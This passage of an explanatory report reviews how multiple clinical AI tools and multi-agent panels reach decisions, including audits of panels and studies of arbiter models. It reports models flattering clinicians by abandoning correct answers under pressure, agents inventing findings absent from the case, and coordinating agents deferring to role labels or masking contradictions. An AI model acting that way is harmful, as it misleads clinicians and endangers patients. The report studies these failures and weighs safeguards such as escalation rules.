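CAMP beat voting by 1.7 to 8.2 points. The voting agents all had identical instructions, so CAMP differed both in choosing different specialists for each case and in weighing their arguments. Some of the gain may come from the choice of specialists. On Gemma, two other panel methods scored slightly higher than CAMP, including one with a critic that attacks the first answer.

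With GPT-5.4, by far the strongest of the four models, the full system scored 1.4 points higher than a single agent. It got every diagnosis right for 75.65% of patients, compared with 74.65% for the single agent, a difference of 20 patients in 2,000. Panels seem to help less as their models improve, much as physicians' opinions added least to the best models in the pooling study.

Using seven specialists instead of three didn't help either. In a test on 200 cases, F1 rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three, but was 68.2 with seven. Lu and colleagues suggest that extra specialists mostly repeat points others have already covered.

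The rule for neutral votes would be risky for a patient like Ruth. Suppose the specialists had to judge whether she has a bleed, and two stayed neutral because nobody knows how the metal clip affects the scan. CAMP would fall back on the attending agent's first impression and give a firm answer. The panel's lack of knowledge would be a good reason to call a radiologist, but CAMP has no step for handing a case to a person. A hospital could easily add one, since the system records every vote.

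### What an audit found inside the panels

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* examined how panels reach their answers. It tested six published panel designs on 600 medical questions, half of them about images. Each design ran on four different models per question, giving 14,400 cases.

The designs differ in how they resolve disagreements between agents. In MedAgents and ColaCare, a coordinating agent summarises the opinions, and the other agents review the summary until they agree or run out of rounds. In Multi-Agent Conversation, a supervisor decides whether the agents have reached a consensus. ReConcile has no coordinator and weights each agent's vote by its stated confidence. HealthcareAgent has safety reviewers check a preliminary answer. MDAgents gives easy questions to one agent and the hardest ones to a series of teams.

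A language model audited the exchanges at set points for ten kinds of failure. The table shows six of them.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeated earlier views without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| An agent in a specialist role gave only generic reasoning | 42.73% |
| The final step relied on an agent's role instead of checking the evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% |
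| An agent reported a finding that was not in the case | 16.63% |
| The final step merged arguments that contradict each other | 5.48% |
| The final step kept a wrong majority answer over a correct minority view | 5.11% |

The first figure is less serious than it looks, because a case is counted if its discussion contains even one repetition, and repeating a correct view does no direct harm. But the auditor also found repetition at 86.89% of the individual points it checked, so most of the discussion did not re-examine the evidence as a patient would hope a team of specialists would.

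Authority bias means that the final step accepted a claim because of who made it, whether or not the claim was true, so it is not an error rate. In one case, two specialist agents gave the same answer about a pelvic CT scan, but the coordinating agent chose a different answer because it came from the agent labeled "Radiology". Deferring to the radiologist might be reasonable among human doctors, since a radiologist has years of training that the others lack, but the panel's "radiologist" was the same model as the other agents with a different instruction.

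The rate of suppressed minority views, 5.11% overall, must be higher among disputed cases, because this failure can occur only when at least one agent has the right answer and the majority has a wrong one. In one such case, an agent in a radiology role correctly reported that the fluid-filled spaces in a brain were enlarged, but two others thought the spaces looked normal, and the panel went with the majority.

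The final step kept the wrong majority in 17% to 19% of the checks in the second and third rounds, compared with about 4% in the first. Authority bias rose from 35.30% in the first round of summaries to 68.75% in the third. The researchers see this as evidence that coordinating agents increasingly treat earlier discussion as established fact. That may be part of the reason, but the rise could also partly reflect harder cases. Several of the designs stop as soon as the agents agree, so only the cases they still disagree on reach a third round.

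Merging contradictory arguments is rarer overall, but it may be the hardest failure for a clinician to notice. In one case, three specialists chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the coordinating agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Something similar could easily happen with Ruth. If one agent recommended fluid and another a diuretic, a coordinating agent might write that she needs "careful fluid management". That would fit both recommendations, but her doctor would still not know whether to give fluid or remove it.

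The panels were not reliably more accurate than one model answering alone. Discussion improved results for some combinations of model and question set, but many panels scored lower than the single model when it was already strong.

### How far to trust the auditor

The researchers checked their auditor on 400 examples, with 20 it had flagged and 20 it had cleared for each of the ten failures. Three medical experts judged each example, and their majority view served as the correct answer. The auditor's average sensitivity was 96.5% and its specificity 80.8%. Its agreement with the experts (a kappa of 0.73) compares well with their agreement among themselves (0.63 on a related measure for more than two judges).

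The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged examples, or about a quarter, so the rates for common failures are probably somewhat too high. The auditor did worst on invented findings and generic reasoning, which the experts also found harder to judge than many other failures. The auditor also ran on Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models under audit. Even if a quarter of the flags for authority bias were false, authority bias would still affect about one case in five.

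The questions were multiple choice and came from exams, research abstracts and image collections. A panel that could order tests, as MAI-DxO can, might repeat itself less because it would have new evidence to discuss.

### Why agreement within one model is weak evidence

Agreement among agents, like agreement among tools that read the same scans, is weaker evidence when they share more errors. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. When all three agree, their answer is 98.5% likely to be right if their errors are independent, but only 80% likely if they always give the same answer.

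Agents that share a model are likely to be nearer 80% than 98.5%. They learned from the same text and have the same gaps, and telling one agent to reason as a neurologist doesn't give it training the others lack. Discussion reduces their independence further, because each agent reads what the others have written. In one of the audited cases, an agent shown a photograph of a specimen chose the right answer but mistook the label for a surgical clamp. Later agents built on that description without going back to the photograph, and the panel unanimously settled on a wrong answer.

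Using models from several developers might help, although better models tend to share more of their errors even when they come from different developers. The audit can't show how much it would help, because it used one model per panel to isolate the effect of the discussion.

### Models that change a right answer

An AI arbiter that considers clinicians' views must also keep a correct answer when they wrongly disagree. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested this with 308 exam-style questions, each with five possible answers. GPT-4o first answered every question. For the 216 it got right, they then told it that somebody disagreed. The table shows how often it switched to a wrong answer.

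| Who disagreed | Proposed a particular wrong answer | Said only that the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Three physicians | 22.0% | 9.7% |
| Hospital review committee | 24.1% | 29.6% |

The model received no new evidence about the patient. When the researchers told it that the current clinical guideline supported its original answer, the rate fell to between 0% and 1.3% in every condition. But the model had no way to check the guideline, so a false claim that a guideline supported a wrong answer might have protected the error just as well, though the experiment did not test this.

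A supporting argument had a larger effect than rank or numbers. The researchers had GPT-4o write a plausible case for each wrong answer and presented it as a physician's view. GPT-4o gave up its right answer in 31.2% of these trials, compared with 1.2% when the physician gave no argument. It also accepted 93.5% of corrections that came with a valid argument, compared with 19.6% of those without one. So the model responded more to good arguments than to bad ones, but a doctor's confident and mistaken explanation would still have a fair chance of persuading it.

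GPT-4o is an old model, but Zhu and colleagues found some of the same tendencies in Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026. In a simpler test, where the model saw the case and a clinician's answer together, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a medical student's answer in 3.5% of disagreements and to a specialist's in 14.4%, compared with 2.0% and 12.8% for GPT-4o.

Some of this deference is reasonable. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 that a physician had been right in all nine previous cases and the model in none, it accepted 69.5% of the physician's corrections, up from 32.2% with no history. It also gave up 11.1% of its right answers, up from 1.6%. The weighted pooling rules also give more weight to a judge with a better record, but they calculate that record from real cases, while the model relied on the record it was given. The effect of nationality is harder to defend. All three models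 in the study followed US physicians more often than those from any of the other four countries tested.

The model's stated confidence would not have exposed these errors. In high-risk cases with strong evidence, GPT-4o's stated confidence after input from a physician with a perfect record averaged 91.5 out of 100 for wrong decisions and 92.0 for right ones. A hospital that reviewed only the arbiter's uncertain decisions would miss most of these errors.

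### Steering by what clinicians type first

Clinicians can also influence a model without arguing, by including their own ideas in the request. Lopez and colleagues, whose expert lists made models more likely to include the right diagnosis, also tested lists that left it out. Although the models were told to do their own analysis, they included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average with these lists than when working alone, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of 21 model versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points without extended reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with it, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

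The misleading notes also recommended next steps that an inexperienced doctor might take. Clinical experts had graded each step by how much harm it could do. Over 20 runs, the models repeated an average of 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

Running the same case many times and taking a vote offers some protection, because the vote removes a model's occasional mistakes, though not its consistent ones. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs, the share of potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The same filter removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that expert notes had suggested. For GPT-4o, the share of potentially fatal steps fell from 77.8% but was still 29.6%.

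A simpler measure was to add a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes. For GPT-5, this and two similar prompts recovered the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading notes, without reducing the benefit of expert notes. But none of the prompts reliably reduced the number of potentially fatal steps that GPT-5 repeated, and one increased it.

### Too compliant or too stubborn

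Lopez and colleagues then argued with the models. If a model had chosen a wrong diagnosis, they made the case for the right one, and if it had chosen the right one, they made the case for a plausible wrong one. A good arbiter would change its answer only in the first case.

The last column of the table estimates what these rates would mean for 100 disputes in which the clinician is right 50 times and the model 50 times. It shows how many more disputes would end correctly than if the model had ignored the clinician:

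gain = 50 × share of wrong answers corrected − 50 × share of right answers abandoned

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Gain per 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 20 |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 10 |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 11.9% | 6.6% | 3 |

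GPT-4o and Llama were useless as arbiters in this test because they accepted almost anything. The thinking version of Qwen3 was nearly as unhelpful because it almost never changed its answer. GPT-5 could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. With more reasoning, it kept right answers much more often but also rejected most valid corrections, so it gained less from the exchange.

The best reasoning setting depends on how often the clinician is right. If clinicians were right in 80 of the 100 disputes, GPT-5 without extended reasoning would gain 60 and the version with the most reasoning would gain 20. GPT-4o would also gain about 60 by repeating the clinician's answer. A compliant model performs well when clinicians are usually right, but then the hospital doesn't need an arbiter.

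GPT-4o's 97% is far above the 31.2% that Zhu and colleagues measured with fabricated arguments. The 97% came from much harder cases, for which the researchers had chosen wrong diagnoses that were difficult to dismiss. The contrast suggests that a model's firmness on exam questions is a poor predictor of how it will behave on the difficult cases that reach an arbiter.

Even the effect of giving reasons varies between models. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned 45.7% of its right answers when the wrong diagnosis came with an argument and 16.5% when it came as a bare claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 42.9% when given an argument and 73.9% when given a bare claim. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare claim as an authoritative judgement, though they did not test this. A hospital would have to test the specific model and reasoning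 setting it uses, and test again after an update.

Both studies give hospitals that still want an AI arbiter a further reason to get the model's own answer before showing it other opinions. It would also be sensible to remove names, ranks and nationalities from those opinions, since these details influenced the models but contain no information about the patient. Neither study tested whether these steps would make a model better at settling disputes.

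### Showing the disagreement to clinicians

An AI arbiter's record of a dispute may be useful even if its decision is unreliable. In *CHORAL*, Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a panel for psychiatric follow-up that keeps its disagreements visible. Four agents, one each for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep, read the same data on a person's sleep, movement, phone use and questionnaire answers. Each writes its assessment before seeing the others'. An orchestrator agent then combines the assessments, and the four agents can object to its draft in up to three rounds. The clinician sees a summary first and can open the objections and the evidence behind them.

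The researchers had the panel use records from 74 college students to predict whether each problem would be present about two weeks later. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 67.3%. A single agent with the same data reached 63.9%, and assuming that nothing would change gave 67.2%. However, that assumption can never predict a deterioration, while the panel correctly predicted 118 of 295.

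A version without the orchestrator caught more deteriorations (137) but raised far more false alarms. The published rates imply that the orchestrator removed about 129 false alarms but missed 19 more deteriorations. Like the human arbiters in breast screening, it acted mainly as a filter. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a missed deterioration.

Koh and colleagues also had 22 psychiatry clinicians review two cases with CHORAL and two with the single agent. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated CHORAL higher for identifying alternative interpretations (5.41 against 4.25) and for finding grounds to challenge the system's judgement (5.07 against 4.45). They also found it easier to separate what they could rely on from what they needed to verify (5.11 against 4.61). One clinician said that a disagreement had shown which part of the prognosis was still uncertain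 and gave a reason to ask the patient a more specific question.

These ratings measure how well supported the clinicians felt. The study did not test whether clinicians relied on the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. CHORAL also differed from the single agent in how it retrieved and displayed evidence. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, visible dissent helped people keep their own right answers but made them less likely to accept correct advice, and CHORAL could have the same effect.

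One clinician said they probably would not read every exchange between the agents, but found it reassuring "just knowing that the final answer was checked from several angles". That reassurance could be misplaced, because Koh and colleagues warn that CHORAL's agents all run on one model, so their agreement is not independent corroboration. Clinicians also said they would not have time to read the full discussion during a visit. They wanted to see where the agents disagreed, what changed as a result and what remained unresolved, preferably before the patient came in. Ruth's blood pressure is 94 over 50, so her doctor would have time for perhaps one line: the tools disagree about fluid, and neither has considered both her blood pressure and her lungs.

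## Patients who fall outside or between the tools' domains

The unresolved conflict over Ruth's fluid shows one of three kinds of gap that a set of tools can leave:

- The tool cannot process the input, for example because the scan shows the wrong view.
- The patient belongs to a group for which nobody built or tested the tool, as Ruth may with her metal clip.
- The patient has several conditions, and a different tool covers each.

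When a tool can't read a scan, the missing result is usually visible. Patients who have several conditions or belong to a group the tools weren't tested on are harder to spot, because every tool may still return a result. Most of the evidence concerns one tool at a time. The main exception is a comparison of four tools on the same mammograms.

### Images a tool cannot read

In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran four algorithms on stored mammograms from two NHS screening sites. Each algorithm estimates the risk that a woman whose mammogram looks normal will later develop breast cancer. On the first attempt, the algorithms failed to process 1,121, 337, 16 and 2 of the 113,663 mammograms, a failure rate of at most 0.99%. Some fixes changed or deleted labels in the image files, which suggests that the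 pictures themselves were usable.

Those rates leave out 23,238 mammograms, 17% of the original collection, which the researchers had removed beforehand. Of these, 17,082 had non-standard views, 1,202 had labels indicating breast implants, and 4,471 were extra mammograms of women already in the study. Excluding the repeats, about one mammogram in seven was never given to the tools. The London study of AI as a second reader also excluded women with implants or extra views. A failure rate below 1% is not evidence that the tools could process such images, though some might have.

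The chance of a missing result grows with the number of tools. Commercial tools that detect bleeding in the head have technical failure rates of 1.9% to 5.2%, according to the pooled analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*. If four tools each failed independently on 3% of patients, about 11% would lack at least one result. The hospital may never learn why a tool failed. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs rejected 34 scans in a study of about 5,000, and the evaluators could not investigate the reasons.

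A hospital could substitute another tool, but two tools that can read the same image may give very different results. When Rothwell and colleagues took the 4% of women with the highest scores from each algorithm, the best algorithm picked out 19.7% of the 1,225 future cancers and the worst picked out 10.4%. Many of the cancers were flagged by only one algorithm. The weakest algorithm also did worse on images from Philips machines than on those from GE machines, with an AUROC of 0.62 against about 0.68.

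### A fracture tool and children with brittle bones

Osteogenesis imperfecta is a genetic condition, affecting about one person in 10,000, that makes bones break easily. Repeated breaks and healing can make the bones look unusual on X-rays. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial fracture tool on 107 X-ray examinations of 48 children with the condition at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging read the X-rays alone, then read them again at least eight weeks later with the tool's marks. Two other senior radiologists, who also had clinical details and any earlier X-rays, agreed on the reference answers.

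The tool's maker had not trained it specifically for fragile bones, but describes it as suitable for adults and children and sets no lower age limit. Checking each patient's age against the label would therefore have excluded none of these children.

| Per examination | Tool alone | Radiologists alone (average) | Radiologists with the tool (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 83.4% | 90.7% |
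| Sensitivity | 86.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| Specificity | 57.1% | 76.5% | 88.8% |
| Agreement between radiologists (kappa) | | 0.52 | 0.74 |

In an earlier study of 478 children aged 6 to 13, the same tool had a specificity of 84.6%. Pauling and colleagues think the children's condition probably explains the drop, though they had no comparison group without it. The type of fracture may also have mattered. Of the 206 fractures in their study, 166 were already healing, whereas the earlier study took place in an emergency setting, where fresh fractures are probably more common.

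In 86 instances, at least five of the seven radiologists reading alone contradicted the tool. The radiologists were right in 76 (88%). The tool had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and raised a false alarm in the other 24. In the ten where the tool was right, the radiologists had usually seen a fracture that wasn't there.

This is good evidence for trusting several specialists over the tool, which was seldom right when five radiologists agreed on a different answer. It is weaker evidence for trusting a single radiologist over it. Requiring five to agree removes most individual mistakes, and the reference answers also came from radiologists, which may have tilted the comparison in their favour. When individual radiologists changed their answer about an image to match the tool's, the change was right 83% of the time.

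The tool's marks were much more reliable than the absence of a mark. When radiologists changed a reading in line with the tool, they were right 89% of the time if they added a fracture but only 54% of the time if they withdrew one. With the tool's help, the average radiologist made 22 fewer false marks but also found about six fewer of the 206 fractures. Sensitivity in the table still rose because it is measured per examination, and a radiologist could miss one fracture in an examination and still correctly call the examination positive.

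Pauling and colleagues suggest that agreement between the radiologists rose because the tool gave them a common reference. Overall accuracy rose too. But the radiologists' opinions were no longer independent, so a hospital that wants a second opinion on such a child should ask someone who has not seen the tool's output. The study had no group that read the X-rays twice without the tool, so practice may explain part of both improvements.

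### Sound treatments that do harm together

Doctors had difficulty treating patients with several conditions long before AI, because most clinical guidelines address a single disease. According to *Assessing the extent of drug interactions among patients with multimorbidity*, an older study protocol, only four of 250 guidelines from NICE, which writes national guidance for England, accounted for more than one condition.

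*Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) examined what would happen if doctors followed 12 NICE guidelines together. It found 133 potentially serious interactions involving drugs recommended for type 2 diabetes, 111 for heart failure and 89 for depression. The heart failure guideline explicitly discussed none of its 111. "Potentially serious" refers to the severity of the possible harm, not its likelihood. The guidelines date from 2006 to 2011, so the counts are out of date, but a tool based on a single guideline could easily leave out the same kind of interaction.

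*A Clinical Framework for Antithrombotic Review in Anticoagulated Patients* (Sanjogita, Qaiser and Ali, 2026) describes a patient who takes an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. Three years earlier, doctors put a stent in a narrowed heart artery and prescribed aspirin to keep clots from forming there. A tool for atrial fibrillation would recommend the anticoagulant, and a tool for coronary disease might well recommend aspirin. Doctors had a good reason to prescribe each drug, but both increase the risk of bleeding.

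The AQUATIC trial, which Lemesle, Didier and Steg (2025), in *Aspirin in Patients with Chronic Coronary Syndrome Receiving Oral Anticoagulation*, reported with colleagues, tested the combination. It enrolled 872 patients in France who were taking a long-term anticoagulant, had received a stent more than six months earlier and were at high risk of further clots. Half added aspirin and half added a placebo. ESC (2025), the European Society of Cardiology, gives these results after a median of 2.2 years:

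| Outcome | Anticoagulant and aspirin | Anticoagulant and placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 13.4% | 8.4% |
| Major bleeding | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| Heart attack, stroke or another major cardiovascular event | 16.9% | 12.1% |

For every 100 such patients, aspirin would lead to about five more deaths and seven more major bleeds. The trial was stopped early because of the deaths, so the size of the harm is less certain than these figures make it seem.

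Sanjogita and colleagues summarise European guidance for patients on anticoagulants who receive a stent for stable coronary disease. Selected patients continue aspirin for up to 30 days. Patients generally take clopidogrel, another antiplatelet drug, alongside the anticoagulant for up to six months, or twelve if their risk of clots is high. After that, they take the anticoagulant alone. Patients with a mechanical heart valve or an earlier clot in a stent need separate assessment. Because treatment depends mainly on how long ago the stent was placed, two tools could not settle a disagreement by comparing their confidence. A tool given only the diagnosis "coronary artery disease" can't apply the guidance.

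Ruth's doctor can at least see that giving fluid and removing it are opposites. Here one tool recommends an anticoagulant, the other recommends aspirin, and neither recommends against the other's drug. A system that alerts doctors only when tools contradict each other would not issue an alert.

### Finding conflicts between guidelines by computer

Researchers have tried to detect such conflicts before they reach a patient. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, describe a method with three main steps:

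1. Language-model agents turn each recommendation into a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if the patient has diabetes and moderate kidney disease, recommend the drug".
2. A logic solver, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together, looks for pairs of rules whose conditions one patient could meet at the same time.
3. If one rule recommends a drug and the other prohibits it, the program reports a conflict.

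Xie and Du applied this to 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs used for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. They found 37 pairs of rules that gave opposite advice for the same patients, and 115 in which one rule covered a subgroup of the other's patients. In another 2,442 pairs, the rules conflicted only for patients who met both rules' conditions. For example, one rule recommends the drugs for diabetes with kidney disease, and another prohibits them in patients with symptoms of low blood pressure.

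The figure of 2,442 overstates the problem because it counts pairs of rules. A drug's warning about low blood pressure adds one conflict for every rule that recommends the drug for patients who might also have it. The count also doesn't show how many patients have both conditions.

Translating the text into rules was the weak point. An expert checked 565 rules and found about a fifth of them wrong. The most common error was losing context, such as omitting diabetes from a rule that appeared under the heading "Treatment for T2DM". The expert corrected these errors before the solver counted the conflicts.

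In a test on 226 pairs of rules, 97 of which conflicted, the method found about 87 of the conflicts without human correction. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, found about 18. But Xie and Du built the test from their own system's output, which experts then checked, so the test may leave out conflicts that the system overlooked.

The solver would also miss the aspirin problem unless a guideline had a rule about the combination. It checks for opposite advice about the same drug and treats recommendations for two different drugs as independent.

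*ROAD2H* (Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that plans treatment for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in people who also have heart or kidney disease. The system records what each treatment does to the patient as well as when to give it. Beta-agonist inhalers, for example, help breathing but can disturb the heart's rhythm. When the system finds this conflict, it looks for an alternative, such as an inhaler that works differently, and offers conflict-free plans with an explanation. Five lung specialists reviewed 20 simulated cases and agreed with one of the proposed plans 98% of the time. This is encouraging, but the specialists could choose among plans, no heart or kidney specialist took part, and the system can find only the conflicts that somebody has entered.

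Some conflicts between guidelines have no agreed answer. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a question-answering system with a registry of known disputes. If a clinician asks whether a patient with chronic fatigue syndrome should exercise, the system presents the opposing positions of NICE and IQWiG, a German institute, instead of choosing one. An older method in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Comorbidity* merges guidelines where it can and leaves unresolved conflicts to physicians.

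### One tool for several conditions

A developer can also build a single tool that accounts for all of a patient's conditions. OPTIMAL, a project in England, is developing one that uses GP records to predict how different drugs would affect the condition being treated, the patient's other conditions and the risk of new ones.

d’Elia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of an AI-based clinical decision support tool for prescribing*, showed a mock-up to 15 prescribers: ten GPs or trainee GPs, three nurses and two pharmacists. They discussed an invented patient with diabetes, obesity, heart disease, high blood pressure and depression, who needed an antidepressant. Most liked the tool, and some said it made them reconsider their first choice of drug.

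The GPs were less sure what to do if the tool and a guideline disagreed. One doubted that anyone could consult both in a ten-minute appointment and said "you'd almost have to go in choosing one". Another would follow the tool, partly for fear of legal trouble. A third worried that the tool might promote a drug unsafe for the patient because it had no built-in check against guidelines.

The tool's predictions and the guidelines also rest on different kinds of evidence. Like the sepsis recommender, the tool learns from past treatment, so it can attribute outcomes to a drug that were really due to doctors' reasons for choosing it. Guidelines tend to rely on trials, which are better at separating a drug's effects from those reasons, but the trials may have included few patients with the same mix of conditions. When the tool and the guidelines disagree, a prescriber needs to know which kind of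 evidence each is based on.

*Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care* (Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about the same project with 18 patients who had several long-term conditions. The patients valued a summary of their health but wanted a clinician to explain the results and keep control of the decision. Both sets of interviews recorded only views, and nobody prescribed anything, so the interviews can't show whether the tool would lead to better treatment or how often it would conflict with guidelines.

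### Checking whether a tool applies

The simplest way to detect a gap is an eligibility check, which compares the patient's record and the image file with the tool's stated scope before the tool runs. It might check age, body part, type of scan and implants. It can fail if the information is missing or wrong, or if the stated scope is too broad.

Image labels can be incomplete or wrong. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* found that a label meant to describe the image gave the view in only 12,580 of 22,274 cases, and in 364 of those it would have led a computer to treat a side view as a frontal one. Medical records have gaps too. The patients Spurway and colleagues interviewed complained of having to repeat their history because services did not share records. If another hospital treated Ruth's weak artery, her clip may be recorded only in an old letter.

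An AI model can examine the image itself instead of relying on the label, but it can also make mistakes. *VLM-Assisted Routing and HU-Traceable DICOM Adaptation for Lumbar CT HU Measurement* (2026) describes a model that prepares scans for a tool measuring the density of the lower spine. In stress tests on public scan collections, the system sometimes accepted unsuitable scans or selected the wrong target.

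Even when a tool's scope is clear, it may be unclear what the tool would do with an image outside that scope. The maker of the Rayvolve X-ray software does not support images of the skull, face or teeth. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* excluded these images from its tests, so its results can't show whether the software would refuse one or confidently report a finding.

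### Confident answers outside a tool's scope

A tool can be highly confident about a patient it was never designed to assess. Many classifiers give each possible answer a raw score and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

probability of A = e^(score for A) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers the tool knows

Suppose a tool can identify three types of tumour, A, B and C, and a sample of a fourth type scores 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The tool will report type A with 94% confidence. It cannot report the fourth type, so the 94% shows only that the sample looks more like A than like B or C. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes such cases as rare but particularly dangerous in tools that classify tumours from chemical marks on their DNA.

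Developers therefore add separate checks for unfamiliar inputs. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes four for a chest X-ray tool. Three use the tool's outputs, including one that flags an image if no diagnosis scores highly. The fourth measures how far the tool's representation of the image is from its representations of the training images. A picture of a leg submitted by mistake should be easy to flag, but an X-ray of a child with brittle bones may have features close to those of ordinary X-rays, so the check could miss it. The check can also flag an image that is unusual in a way that doesn't affect the answer.

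The more useful test is whether a check catches actual failures. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that a Texas cancer centre was already using to outline the liver on CT scans. Clinicians judged that 13 of 400 outlines from the centre's own database and 5 of 100 from an external one needed major editing, which counted as failure. Common causes included an enlarged left side of the liver, multiple cysts and widespread tumours.

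The researchers compared six ways of detecting these failures. One relied on the tool's confidence in its own outline. The best had five copies of the model each draw an outline, then measured how much of each pair's boundaries lay within 2 millimetres of each other. The counts in the table are estimates based on the published rates.

| Check | Failures caught, own database (13) | Failures caught, external (5) | Good outlines flagged, own database (387) | Good outlines flagged, external (95) |
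|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's own confidence | 7 | 2 | 77 | 46 |
| Comparison of five copies | 13 | 5 | 46 | 22 |

The tool's own confidence missed half of the failures and flagged almost half of the good external outlines. Comparing copies caught every failure, though only about one in five of its alerts was a real failure. With only 18 failures, its true catch rate could be below 100%, since a check that catches 85% of failures would catch all 18 about one time in twenty. Comparing copies would also miss an error that all five made, and the chest X-ray models that Lockfisch and colleagues trained often made the same errors.

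Both checks need a threshold, and setting one requires examples of the tool failing. Bennett and colleagues used another 400 of the centre's scans, including 52 that a radiologist had identified by hand as failures. Both checks raised proportionally more false alarms on the external scans. A hospital may need to repeat this work for its own patients and again after a software update. The better the tool is, the longer it will take to find enough failures.

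### Mapping what several tools cover

Eligibility checks and checks for unfamiliar inputs look at one tool at a time. To find gaps between tools, a hospital can draw up a coverage map that shows which patients each tool's developers tested. An invented map for Ruth might look like this:

| Feature of the case | Bleeding tool | Deterioration score | Sepsis recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal clip in the brain | Excluded from testing | Not relevant | Not relevant |
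| Sepsis | Not relevant | Tested | Tested |
| Heart failure | Not relevant | Tested | Tested |
| Sepsis and heart failure together | Not relevant | No separate results | No separate results |

The map has no column for the general-purpose language model because that model has no stated scope. Without the last row, the map would suggest that the sepsis recommender was suitable for Ruth. A tool can do well on average and still do badly when a patient has several problems at once, as the real sepsis tool did in patients with abnormal results in several body systems.

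Marking a tool as "tested" also doesn't show how well it performed. A map of the four mammogram algorithms could mark them all as tested on both makes of machine, even though one did noticeably worse on Philips images. The map would therefore have to include the test results, and someone would have to update it whenever the hospital changed a tool or a scanner.

No map can include every combination. Twenty conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and few studies are large enough to report results for each. A hospital could start with combinations that are common among its patients and known to change treatment, as Dumbreck and colleagues suggest for guidelines. In their data, chronic kidney disease accounted for most of the conflicts between a recommended drug and another disease. It affected about 23% of patients with heart failure and 14% of those with type 2 diabetes, but only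 4% of those with depression.

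## How to design an escalation rule

Knowing that no tool covers a patient, or that two tools disagree, helps only if somebody acts on it. An escalation rule sets in advance who must act and how soon. It has six parts, shown here for the conflict over Ruth's fluid.

| Part | What it settles | A possible rule for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which cases leave the normal route | Two tools recommend opposite treatments for a patient with low blood pressure |
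| Recipient | Who decides | The intensive care doctor on call |
| Information | What the recipient gets | The question, her vital signs, her heart failure, the state of her lungs, and what each tool took into account |
| Time limit | When the case moves on if nobody answers | After 20 minutes, to the senior emergency doctor |
| Interim action | What happens meanwhile | Start antibiotics and check her blood pressure every five minutes. If it falls below an agreed level, the doctor at the bedside acts without waiting |
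| Record | What the hospital keeps | The first doctor's plan, the final decision, the time taken and how Ruth did |

The interim action is easy to leave out, but waiting is also a treatment decision. If her doctor does nothing for 20 minutes, Ruth's blood pressure stays low all that time. A good starting point is any treatment nobody disputes, which in Ruth's case is antibiotics.

### Choosing the triggers

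| Trigger | Cases it catches | Cases it misses or sends needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Those where at least one judge is wrong, or where two pieces of advice conflict | Misses errors that every judge shares |
| Low confidence | Borderline results, such as Ruth's bleeding score of 0.48 | Misses confident errors |
| Out of scope | Patients the tool's developers did not test, even if its score looks normal | Misses patients whose records are incomplete |
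| High stakes | Decisions where a mistake would do great harm, whatever the tools' output | Sends many cases that nobody doubts |

The evidence favours using disagreement to trigger escalation over using a tool's own confidence, though the evidence for each comes from a different task. Contested head scans in Stockholm were far more likely than others to show a bleed, while the liver-outlining tool's confidence missed half of its failures. But only a trigger for out-of-scope cases would reliably catch Ruth's metal clip, so a hospital will probably need several triggers.

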